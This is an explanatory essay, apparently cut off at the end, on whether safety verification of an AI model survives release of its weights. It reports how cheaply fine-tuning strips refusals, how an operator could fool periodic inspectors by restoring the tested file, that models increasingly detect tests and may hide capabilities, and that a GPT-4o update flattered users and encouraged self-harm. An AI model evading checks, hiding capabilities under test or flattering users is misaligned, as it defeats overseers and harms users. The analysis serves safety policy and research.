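# Does the verification of an AI model lapse at once when its weights are released, or decay over time?

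## What is checked in a model, and what changes when its weights are released

An AI model of the kind behind current chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, which hold what the model learned in training. Together with some fairly standard software, the weights determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (an API). Others publish it for anyone to download, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. Well-known examples are DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers do not publish the training code or data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

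Before a model reaches the public, its developer often tests it for safety, and sometimes a government institute or an outside auditor does too. Each test examines one exact set of weights, called a *snapshot*. While only the developer holds the weights, it can ensure that people use the snapshot that passed. Once the weights are public, anyone can alter their own copy. It is disputed whether the test result then becomes meaningless at once or keeps some value that declines over time.

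### Refusals, fine-tuning and custody

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. Some of that text is harmful. A common remedy is *refusal training*, which teaches the finished model to decline requests such as those for help building a weapon, but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights.

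*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Practitioners measure it in steps, each of which is one update of the weights. It has many ordinary uses, and Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. It can also undo refusal training. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, describes removing safeguards as quick and cheap.

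*Tampering* here means any change to the weights or internal workings that removes a safeguard or adds a harmful capability. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* uses the word more narrowly, for secret interference with a system during its development.) Safeguards can also erode by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's refusals, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A company that adapts a model for customer service may make it less safe without noticing.

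The last basic term is *custody*, which means control over every usable copy of the weights. A developer can have custody, and in principle a state or an inspected facility can too. The holder can end it deliberately by publishing the weights. Theft would also end it, although as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

### Four claims behind the word "verified"

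Someone who calls a model verified may be making any of four claims, which need different evidence and fare differently after release.

The simplest claim is one of *identity*, that this file is the one the testers tested. Anyone with the file can check it using a cryptographic hash function, which computes a short string, the digest, from a file of any practical size. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US federal standard, defines several such functions. A SHA-256 digest, for example, is always 256 bits long, or 64 characters in the usual notation, whatever the file's size. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different digest, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. So the testers record the digest on the day of the test, and years later anyone with a copy can recompute it and compare. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS)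 Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry format that builds on this. The publisher lists every file in the model with its hash and digitally signs the list, so that a recipient can check who published the model as well as whether it is intact.

A match is therefore strong evidence that a copy is the tested model, but a mismatch shows only that something differs. Users routinely shrink a model by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) or by deleting some of them (pruning), and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists both among the ordinary changes after which a model must be hashed and signed again. The comparison cannot distinguish a harmless compressed copy from a copy without refusals. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a method for recognising from the weights that one model descends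 from another, even after common kinds of further training. This can link a modified copy to its tested parent, but the parent's test results do not carry over to the copy.

A claim about *behaviour* is, for example, that the model declines certain requests. Testers check this by sending it such requests and counting the refusals. But a test of a hosted service usually covers more than the weights. Tse and colleagues observe that an assessor can judge a closed model as the provider runs it, with the provider's standing instructions, refusal training and monitoring. Part of a good result may then be due to components that are not released with the weights.

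A claim of *missing capability* goes further. It means that the model cannot do the task however skilfully someone asks, because it never acquired the knowledge or has truly lost it. This is harder to establish than refusal, because a model can also fail a test by declining to answer or because the testers prompted it badly. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

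The most demanding claim concerns the *worst case*: nobody with a budget *B* can make the model do the thing. It helps to write this out. Let *w* be the tested weights and *T(w, B)* the set of all versions that someone could make from *w* by spending at most *B*. Let *h(v)* be the best score that anyone can draw from a version *v* on some harmful task, and let τ be the score above which the developer considers the model dangerous. The claim of missing capability is

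*h(w)* < τ,

and the worst-case claim is

*h(v)* < τ for every *v* in *T(w, B)*.

The set includes *w* itself, because leaving the model unmodified stays within the budget, so a true worst-case claim also covers the unmodified model. A claim about behaviour, that the model refuses harmful requests phrased in an ordinary way, is much weaker than a worst-case claim or a claim that *h(w)* is low, because *h(w)* can still be high for someone who asks more cleverly.

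The worst-case claim then depends on *B*, which needs a unit (steps, examples, computing time or money) and a size. Tse and colleagues sort possible users into four tiers that suggest the range. The lowest tier is ordinary users, who rely on published tools and do not touch the weights, followed by skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams capable of full fine-tuning, and actors with expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own. A model might satisfy the worst-case claim for one tier and fail it for the next. Testers also cannot try every version in *T(w, B)*. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, since even one standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, its length and several technical settings. In practice, testers report the most harmful version they managed to make, and any claim about what others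 could make is inferred from that.

Few developers report testing deliberately tampered versions of their models. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation of one popular open-weight model from each of ten leading organisations on Hugging Face, the main hosting platform. Six of the ten documents mentioned some safety-related selection of training data. Only OpenAI's, for gpt-oss, reported tests on a tampered version. The other nine developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders have no results to examine.

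### What outsiders can and cannot check after release

The identity claim still holds after publication. The published file's digest never changes, so anyone who downloads the file can confirm that it is the tested snapshot. This check protects the recipient from a file altered in transit, but it doesn't show an outsider what the recipient runs afterwards. People who run a model on their own computers don't send a digest to anyone, and those who have removed the safeguards have every reason not to.

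There is a partial exception. Some companies run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access, and an outsider can at least send these hosts questions and study the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out the problem as one of substitution, in which a provider advertises one model and serves another, for instance a smaller member of the same family. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) adds the subtler case in which the host swaps the model on only some requests. If *P* stands for the distribution of answers from the advertised model and *R* for that of the substitute, the customer receives

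*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*.

An honest host has ε = 0, full substitution means ε = 1, and anything in between is dilution.

No single answer gives dilution away, and honest hosts do not all run a model with the same settings, so an auditor has to tell cheating from ordinary variation. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) does this by counting improbable responses and comparing the count with what the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings. Its developers tried it on 26 honest endpoints and seven that served substitutes, with 143,955 responses in all. It raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on any of the honest endpoints. When another model answered one request in ten, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tried. That is respectable for an audit from text alone, but it still leaves a fair chance of missing a cheat, and it works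 only on a host that answers strangers' questions. A private copy is out of its reach. (Proving from inside a cooperating facility which model runs there is a separate problem.)

A published model is thus the easiest kind to inspect, but it is also the hardest to vouch for in use. Tse and colleagues note that outside researchers can look for flaws and for gaps between what a developer claims and how the model behaves, that red teams (people who attack a system to test it) can use the same tools as real attackers, and that some research on a model's internal workings is impossible without the weights. All of this improves knowledge of the snapshot. With a closed model, outsiders see little of the weights and depend on the developer's word, but the developer knows which version answers each customer.

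### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model adds protections outside the weights. It filters requests and answers, and it can ask customers who they are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. If a flaw appears, it can change the model for every user at once or withdraw it.

Releasing the weights takes filters, monitoring and patches out of the developer's control. A developer may ship filters with the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks this worthwhile as protection against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but anyone running the model can switch them off. The developer can no longer monitor use, because the questions and answers don't pass through its servers. Tse and colleagues stress that it then cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, or even know that it happened. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but it cannot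 make people adopt it.

Developers also lose the ability to recall a model once its weights are released. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken the file down and asked others to do the same, but every existing copy would have kept working.

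Taking the file down still helps. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from the big hosting platforms a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, because it makes copies harder to find, and the UK AI Security Institute expects it to slow the spread. The institute also suggests that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement. Neither measure stops a motivated person who already has the file or knows someone who does.

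Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. They therefore favour opening access in stages, as the UK institute does. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It gave access first to vetted security partners, who examined the model, and then to more users through an API, and it held back the full weights until it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.AI could stop at any point before it released the weights. After that, any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, where people can tamper with it.

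### Lapse or decay

A verification result can lose its value in two ways. It *lapses* if a single event makes it stop holding, and it *decays* if confidence in it falls gradually. A result that decays has a *shelf life*, a period during which people can still rely on it. The dispute is over whether claims about a model's behaviour, missing capabilities and worst case lapse or decay once its weights are public.

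On one view, assurance ends when the weights are released, because anyone can then modify the model and nobody can tell which version is in use. A second view holds that modification still takes effort and skill, so the tested safeguards continue to restrain casual users even though they no longer stop determined ones. On a third view, a developer can allow for modification in advance by testing the most harmful version that could be made within a stated budget. The result still applies after release, but it becomes less reliable over time as the same budget makes more modification possible.

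## The view that assurance ends when the weights leave custody

The strictest of the three views is that nobody can vouch for a model's behaviour once its weights are public. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals quickly and cheaply.
2. They do not need permission from anyone.
3. Outsiders cannot see that they have done it.
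4. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, whether modified or not.

It is supposed to follow that a claim about a model's behaviour is no longer assured once the weights are released, and that an inspector who wants lasting assurance can verify only custody.

The notation of the worst-case claim makes the inference easier to follow. There, *w* is the tested snapshot and *T(w, B)* contains every version that someone could make from it with a budget *B*. Let *r(v)* be the share of harmful requests that a version *v* refuses. Testers measure *r(w)*. While the developer has custody, every user gets *w*, so the measurement describes what they all get. After release, a user may have any version in *T(w, B)*, and an outsider cannot tell which. The only refusal rate that an outsider can guarantee for an unknown copy is therefore the lowest one in the set:

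min *r(v)* over all *v* in *T(w, B)*.

If a small budget brings that minimum close to zero, the guarantee is close to zero too, however high *r(w)* was. Most copies may well still refuse, but the test can't guarantee that any particular one will.

The argument needs all four premises, because some closed models also lose their refusals cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open weights, cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, submitted through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. It concludes that the weakness is not exclusive to open weights. The first premise does hold for this closed model, but the other three do not. The customer has to use OpenAI's service, OpenAI can see the job, and the modified model stays on OpenAI's servers, where the company can switch it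 off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) draws the same contrast between hosted models, where the provider can detect such an attack and revoke the result, and downloaded copies, where nobody can do either.

### The record of time and cost

The first premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it goes back to 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests from seven categories of misuse, while the fine-tuned version refused five. The fine-tuned version did about as well as the original on two tests of general ability. The budget of under $200 covered generating the training data as well as compute,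 though it is often quoted as a compute cost.

A year later Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, did the same to Meta's Llama 3 in minutes. Volkov also estimated that the work had shrunk from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. (A GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI models, and a GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour.) However, Volkov extrapolated the 2022 figure from a training run on a smaller model. The comparison also holds a model's ability constant and lets its size vary. Much smaller models caught up with larger ones over those years, so part of the fall reflects smaller models and would not apply to the largest model of the day. The tests of harmfulness counted whether the model tried to answer, so a high score does not show that the answers were any good.

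The figures from 2025 concern safeguards designed specifically to resist tampering. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that people can easily undo the current ones. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), published ahead of the 2026 edition, reported much the same of "unlearning", training meant to suppress harmful knowledge. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that the best safeguards added after pretraining usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. Casper, who works on such defences, called progress very limited but expected better techniques soon.

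By 2026 the evidence included journalists' own tests. The Financial Times modified Meta's Llama 3.3 and reported on it in an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The same month, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) described how ordinary users had become able to make such modifications. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an independent safety evaluation, from April 2026, of a much larger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The table gives the time, resources and outcome in each case.

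| Date | Model or safeguard | Time | Resources | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | – | Under $200, including training data; one GPU | Refusals fell from 95% to under 1% | Lermen and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes; 30 with newer techniques | Under $2.50 for the 45-minute run; one GPU | Attempts to answer requests about illegal activities rose from 6% to 97% | Volkov |
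| July 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes; 1 with newer techniques | Under $0.50 for the 5-minute run; one GPU | The same measure rose from 3% to 95% | Volkov |
| August 2025 | Fine-tuning meant to resist tampering | Minutes | A few dozen training examples | Safeguard undone | UK AI Security Institute |
| November 2025 | Unlearning | – | Fewer than 100 training examples | Safeguard reversed | Bengio and colleagues |
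| April 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | About 10 hours of expert work | Under $500 of compute | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% | Nexairi Mentis |
| May 2026 | Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes | No specialist hardware | Model answered questions that the original had refused | The Irish Times |

The rows do not form a single trend, since they cover different models and measure success in different ways. Volkov expected costs to fall a further two- to tenfold during 2025, but the later figures are for different models, so they can't confirm this. The row for Kimi K2.5 also shows that the work does not always take minutes. A specialist needed ten hours on that very large model, and spent more money than Lermen and colleagues had spent on Llama 2. This hardly matters for the lapse argument, because ten hours is still very short compared with the months or years for which people use a model.

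The skill required has changed more clearly than the price. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removal used to take "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now do a job once done by senior staff at a leading lab. His remark was offhand, he sells security services, and Alice took part in the Financial Times's tests. But the newspaper reports doing the removal itself, and Google told it that the problem was "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

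The case for ending assurance at release, rather than at the first modification, is that outsiders can't know when the first modification happens. Volkov notes that 20 days passed before someone published a good modified version of Llama 3 70B, but the developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that he had stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, though the only evidence for this is his own account. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also reports early cases in which misuse spread almost immediately after a release. Public reports leave out private modifications, which may come within minutes of the download. Release is therefore the last moment at which anyone can be sure that the tested behaviour still holds.

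### No permission, no trace and no recall

The second premise is the least controversial. Toh and Jain note that recipients can modify downloaded weights without the developer's cooperation. A licence can forbid such changes, but it is unlikely to deter someone who plans to use the model for a crime.

For a while, cloud companies could at least conceivably have acted as gatekeepers. Lermen and colleagues rented their GPU, so the cloud company could in principle have asked what the job was for. The Financial Times needed no such company, and nobody can refuse the job when a model fits on an ordinary computer. Kimi K2.5 is too large for that, and most people who wanted to modify it would have to rent machines. A cloud provider could still in theory intervene, but it would need some way of recognising the job.

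The third premise concerns what outsiders can detect. Private copies send nothing back to the developer, and their output may not identify them. As Tse and colleagues explain, a company that hosts a model can add a watermark or other label to the model's output. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the label out, and if the developer trained the model to produce one, further fine-tuning can remove that behavior. An investigator who finds a harmful text therefore can't count on tracing it to a model, let alone to a particular modified copy.

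Researchers are working on forensic tools for the models themselves. In the same talk, Casper said investigators who find a model would like to know where it comes from, who last modified it, and how. The UK AI Security Institute compares such techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful although people can evade it with some effort. But investigators need a copy of the model to examine. Many people publish their modified models, and the big hosting sites carry thousands, but someone with serious criminal plans has no reason to upload theirs.

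The fourth premise makes the lapse permanent. If a developer could recall its model, it could restore the assurance by withdrawing the modified copies once it learned of them and reissuing the tested version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which is about the people who might misuse such models, places its "critical boundary" at the point where the weights become public.

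### What a passed inspection guarantees

The effect of fast removal is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that a company runs its own copy of an open-weight model and lets inspectors in every 90 days. At each visit the inspectors compute the file's digest and repeat the refusal test, and the copy passes both. Suppose also that it takes 10 minutes to remove the refusals and that the company starts as soon as the inspectors have left. Ninety days contain 129,600 minutes, so the passed inspection guarantees the tested behaviour for

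10 / 129,600 ≈ 0.008%

of the interval. For the rest of the time the company can run the modified version. Shortly before the next visit it puts the original file back, and the inspectors find the digest they expect. The company could pass every inspection for years while its model had refusals for only about 40 minutes a year, apart from the visits themselves.

More generally, if removal takes a time *m* and inspectors come at intervals of *I*, the guaranteed share of the interval is

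*g* = min(1, *m* / *I*).

The 45 minutes that Volkov needed for Llama 3 70B come to about 0.03%, and the ten hours for Kimi K2.5 come to about 0.5%. Even the estimate for 2022, taken as 200 hours on a single GPU, comes to only 9%, and someone with several GPUs would have finished sooner.

If removal took six months, or about 182 days, scheduled re-inspection would be useful. A company that started just after one visit would still be at work when the inspectors returned on days 90 and 180. They would have two chances to discover the work, and each passed inspection would cover the whole period until the next. But the inspectors would have to examine the company's machines as well as the file. Otherwise the company could show them an untouched original while it worked on a second copy elsewhere.

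Inspectors can't slow the removal down, so they would have to come more often. If removal takes ten minutes, they would have to return every 20 minutes to guarantee even half of the interval between visits. The argument gets from its first conclusion to its second because inspecting that often amounts to continuous supervision of the machines that run the model, and continuous supervision of every usable copy is more or less what custody means.

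The calculation is harsh in assuming that the company changes the weights at once. If the company never changes them, the result holds for all 90 days, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. The inspection guarantees only 0.008%, but the likely figure may be far higher. The calculation is also generous in assuming that the inspectors know who has the model and are allowed to enter the building. After a public release, nobody has a list of the copies, and the inspectors could visit only volunteers, who are probably not the people to worry about.

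### Too small for compute monitoring to notice

If nobody can inspect the copies, a government might try to detect modification through the computing power it uses. Some proposals for overseeing AI rely on this method, since training a leading model takes so many chips for so long that it is hard to hide. Toh and Jain recount that the EU's AI Act also uses computation, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ for reporting to the government.

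Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than training it. Volkov estimates that training a 65-billion-parameter Llama model took more than 100 GPU-years, or about a million GPU-hours. The standard method for removing refusals took three-quarters of a GPU-hour on the similarly sized Llama 3 70B, less than a millionth as much.

The gap is larger still when measured against the legal thresholds. The chip that Volkov used, Nvidia's A100, performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision common in AI work. In 45 minutes that comes to

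3 × 10¹⁴ × 2,700 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ operations,

roughly twelve million times below the European threshold. The more expensive work on Kimi K2.5 is also far below it. If the same chip rents for $2 an hour, which is only an assumption, $500 buys 250 hours and about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is still more than 30,000 times too little to reach the threshold.

Regulators could lower the threshold, but a lower one would cover much legitimate work. A student who adapts a model to a minority language and a criminal who removes its refusals may use the same amount of computation on the same kind of machine. They differ in their training data and purpose, which a count of operations does not measure.

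*The Open-Weight Paradox* lists another possible answer, in which computers keep a verifiable log of training runs and limit the computing power available to unlogged work. This might help with large projects. To prevent removal, however, the limit would have to be less than an hour on a single GPU and apply to personal computers as well, since the Financial Times used no specialist hardware. The paper also lists re-testing a model after modification, which works for a company that reports its changes but not for someone who keeps them secret.

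The large training run that produced the model and the company behind it may still be visible after release. This is partly why people who hold the lapse view put so much emphasis on the period before release, when an identifiable organisation has a known set of machines and a single file.

### Who holds this view

No one seems to have defended the whole argument in print. Its premises are widely accepted, but most people who state them draw a different conclusion.

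Toh and Jain come closest to this view. They write that "prerelease evaluation does not survive open-weight release" because people can cheaply produce versions that the evaluation never covered. They say the model that testers examined and the models that people use drift further apart with each generation of modified copies, and nobody tests those copies before use. But they do not say that only custody can be verified. They propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, with open weights suitable for the lowest tier and the most capable systems available only through controlled access. They also want regulators to ask whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, which they call the test that matters for any open-weight release. If that test can matter for a released model, some results must outlast release. They also concede that weights leak, so custody can fail too.

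Others who accept the premises mostly conclude that developers should test more before release. Lermen and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate the risks of hostile fine-tuning before deciding whether to publish. *Beyond the Binary* calls for assurances for powerful open models while there is still time to intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assessments of the worst that malicious fine-tuning could do. Someone who held the full lapse view could support such tests only to decide whether to withhold the weights, whereas the Singapore group would use them to estimate what will happen after release.

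Anyone who did hold the full view would have to accept that a regulator could not give an open-weight model any credit for a good refusal score, and that almost everything would depend on the decision to publish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* observes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting the most capable open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for invoking it.

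Casper mentions an intermediate arrangement called split deployment, in which a developer publishes most of a model but keeps some of its layers on its own servers. The user then can't run the complete model without the developer, who retains a form of custody. Casper says making this secure, efficient and competitive is still an open problem.

### The argument is about refusals

The premises support the first conclusion quite well for refusals, but the second, that only custody can be verified, is stronger than they justify. The identity claim can still be verified after release. More importantly, the evidence that refusals can be removed quickly and cheaply comes from models that already had the harmful knowledge, whereas a model that never learned something has to be taught it.

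Teaching a model a capability that was kept out of its training seems to be harder than removing its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that removing harmful material from the training data could be over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than safeguards added afterwards. Some developers have begun to rely on this approach. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it plans to publish by 4 November 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The first premise is therefore still unsettled for claims that a model lacks a capability, so the argument does not yet show that such claims end at release.

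## The view that the cost of modification still separates casual from determined users

People who hold the second view accept that a determined person can strip the refusals from a downloaded model, but they think a test of the safeguard keeps part of its value. On their account, a safeguard never guaranteed that it would stop every user, even on a hosted model, because some people found ways around it. It made misuse take more money, time or skill, and some people gave up. Release greatly reduces these requirements, but as long as they don't disappear entirely, some people will still give up. How much value the test keeps depends on how many people the remaining requirements deter.

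Casper and colleagues come close to making the separation of casual from determined users the aim of their field. They write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". That standard doesn't specify for whom it should be onerous. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by noting that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, while highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern.

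### What the price does to each kind of user

Tse and colleagues describe four tiers of users, and the same safeguard is harder for some tiers to remove than for others. The last column below is an inference from published removals of safeguards.

| Tier | What they work with | What removing refusals probably costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Standard software for running models, published prompts, ready-made bypass tools | They cannot do it alone, and depend on what others publish |
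| Skilled developers | A single machine and public tools for fine-tuning and editing models | Minutes to hours on a small or medium-sized model |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can fine-tune a whole model and build software agents around it | Some expert time, even on a very large model |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's | Next to nothing |

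Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect the risk of misuse from these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. The Kimi K2.5 case supports this only in part. The removal used less than $500 of compute, which many people could afford. Running such a large model afterwards is a separate, continuing expense, which may be the more lasting obstacle for a casual user, but not for someone who wants a handful of answers and can rent machines for an afternoon.

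Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability may need to count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because a release reaches all four tiers of users at once and the developer can't exclude any of them. Users in the lower tiers can also use copies modified by those in the higher tiers, which could undo the separation.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of release decisions that treats casual and determined users differently. It compares several options, including publishing the weights with default safeguards and publishing them with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated adversaries gain the same from either, since Commey assumes they can remove the default safeguards. Opportunistic adversaries become more numerous as access gets easier, and default safeguards deter a share δ of their misuse. The safeguards also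 reduce the AI model's value to people who use it for defence, such as software maintainers, by a share *f*.

Let *m* be the yearly harm that opportunists would do without any safeguards, and *V* the yearly value of the defenders' work, in the same units. If the two releases are otherwise alike, it follows from the simplest version of Commey's model that the safeguards are worth shipping when

δ*m* > *fV*.

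Sophisticated adversaries drop out of the comparison because the safeguards make no difference to them. This is the purest form of the graded-cost view, which claims only that δ is well above zero and *f* is small, not that refusals stop experts. Commey therefore advises anyone reviewing a release to measure deterrence and friction separately. A refusal rate measures neither, because it records how often the model declines but not whether the user then gives up, rephrases the request or downloads something else.

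Commey's model also suggests why opportunists deserve the attention. Suppose that people without access to a model find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. Then the share who still lack one after *t* years, and so gain from its release, is

*e*^(−λ*t*).

At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, that share is 39% after one year and 15% after two. For opportunists, who have few other routes, λ is close to zero and the share stays near 100%. Release therefore helps most the people whom default safeguards are best able to deter. These rates are assumptions, though, and Commey finds that the best policy depends strongly on the range of values allowed. States play little part in the argument, because Commey assumes that they can strip the safeguards and may be able to steal or copy a comparable model anyway.

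### Every copy and most copies

A worked example shows how this view and the lapse view can both be right. Suppose that 100,000 people each hold a copy of a model, and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of modifying it in any given month, independently of the others. The numbers are invented, but 100,000 is not an extravagant figure when gpt-oss-120b gets over three million downloads a month. In the first month one should expect

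100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

modified copies. The chance that nobody modifies a copy is

(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ *e*^(−10) ≈ 0.005%.

Yet at the end of that month 99.99% of the copies are exactly as the testers left them.

If each of *N* holders has a small monthly chance *p* of modifying their copy, the chance that every copy is still unchanged after *t* months is about *e*^(−*Npt*), and the expected share of unchanged copies is about *e*^(−*pt*). The chance that every copy is unchanged therefore decays *N* times as fast as the expected share. In the example, that chance halves in about two days, while the share would take about 578 years to halve. The next table shows how these results change with the guess for *p*.

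| Monthly chance that a holder modifies a copy | Chance that all 100,000 copies are unchanged after a month | The same after a year | Share of copies unchanged after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 30% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | Practically zero | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 98.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 88.6% |

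The claim that every copy is safe becomes false within a year or so even if modification is extremely rare, but the claim that most copies are safe remains true even if modification is fairly common. The lapse argument is about what a test guarantees for an unknown copy, so it uses the lowest refusal rate that anyone could bring about. The graded-cost argument is about the average copy. Suppose the original model refuses 95% of harmful requests and a modified version refuses 1%, which are roughly the figures for Llama 2. If 0.1% of copies have been modified, the average copy still refuses about 94.9%.

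The average has a serious weakness, however, because it gives the same weight to a download that somebody tried once and forgot as to one that a fraudster uses every day. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 holders intend harm. The ten modified copies might all belong to curious hobbyists, in which case every ill-intentioned holder still faces the refusals, or they might belong to the ten ill-intentioned holders, in which case the safeguard has failed against everyone it was meant to stop. Either way, 99.99% of copies are unchanged. People would need to know the share of would-be misusers who stop at the refusal, and the count of copies doesn't reveal it.

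The chance *p* is also unlikely to stay constant. As removal comes to need less skill, more holders could do it on a whim. If *p* starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every year, 96% of copies are still unchanged after five years but only about 29% after ten. Few people will be using a ten-year-old model. But if convenient tools make *p* grow faster, the share of unchanged copies could barely move for several years and then fall steeply within the model's useful life.

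### Harms that follow the typical user, and harms that need one capable person

Whether the average case or the exception matters more depends on the harm. Some harms add up across ordinary users. The version of GPT-4o that encouraged self-harm, for instance, was dangerous to people who had no wish to defeat its safeguards. Someone in distress who talks to a chatbot built on an open-weight model is almost certainly talking to a version that nobody has deliberately stripped of its safeguards. Clumsy scams and impulsive harassment may be similar, in that refusals stop some of them and reduce the total harm roughly in proportion. For harms like these, a test of the original snapshot predicts a good deal about what happens after release.

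Other harms need only one success, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the sabotage of a power grid. It is tempting to say that cost is irrelevant here, because someone will always pay it. The arithmetic is less simple. If *k* capable people try and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

Suppose the cost of modification reduces the number of attackers, *k*, from ten to five. If each has a 50% chance of success, the risk that at least one succeeds falls only from 99.9% to 96.9%. If each has a 1% chance, it falls by almost half, from 9.6% to 4.9%. Deterring some attackers therefore helps when the harmful task would remain hard even with an unrestricted model, but does little when the model makes the task easy. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the least able attackers tend to give up first, leaving the more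 dangerous ones.

Synthetic child sexual abuse material does not fit the division between casual and determined users. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating it. Although many people commit this crime, the typical offender seems to use a model that somebody else has modified, so a test of the original would have revealed little about the harm.

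### Rules that go by the size of the modification

If cost separates casual from determined users, lawmakers might hope that it also separates minor changes from serious ones. Two sets of rules have drawn such a line based on the computing power a modification takes.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, broadly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document their models and respect copyright, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too, but the European Commission addresses this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly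 affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

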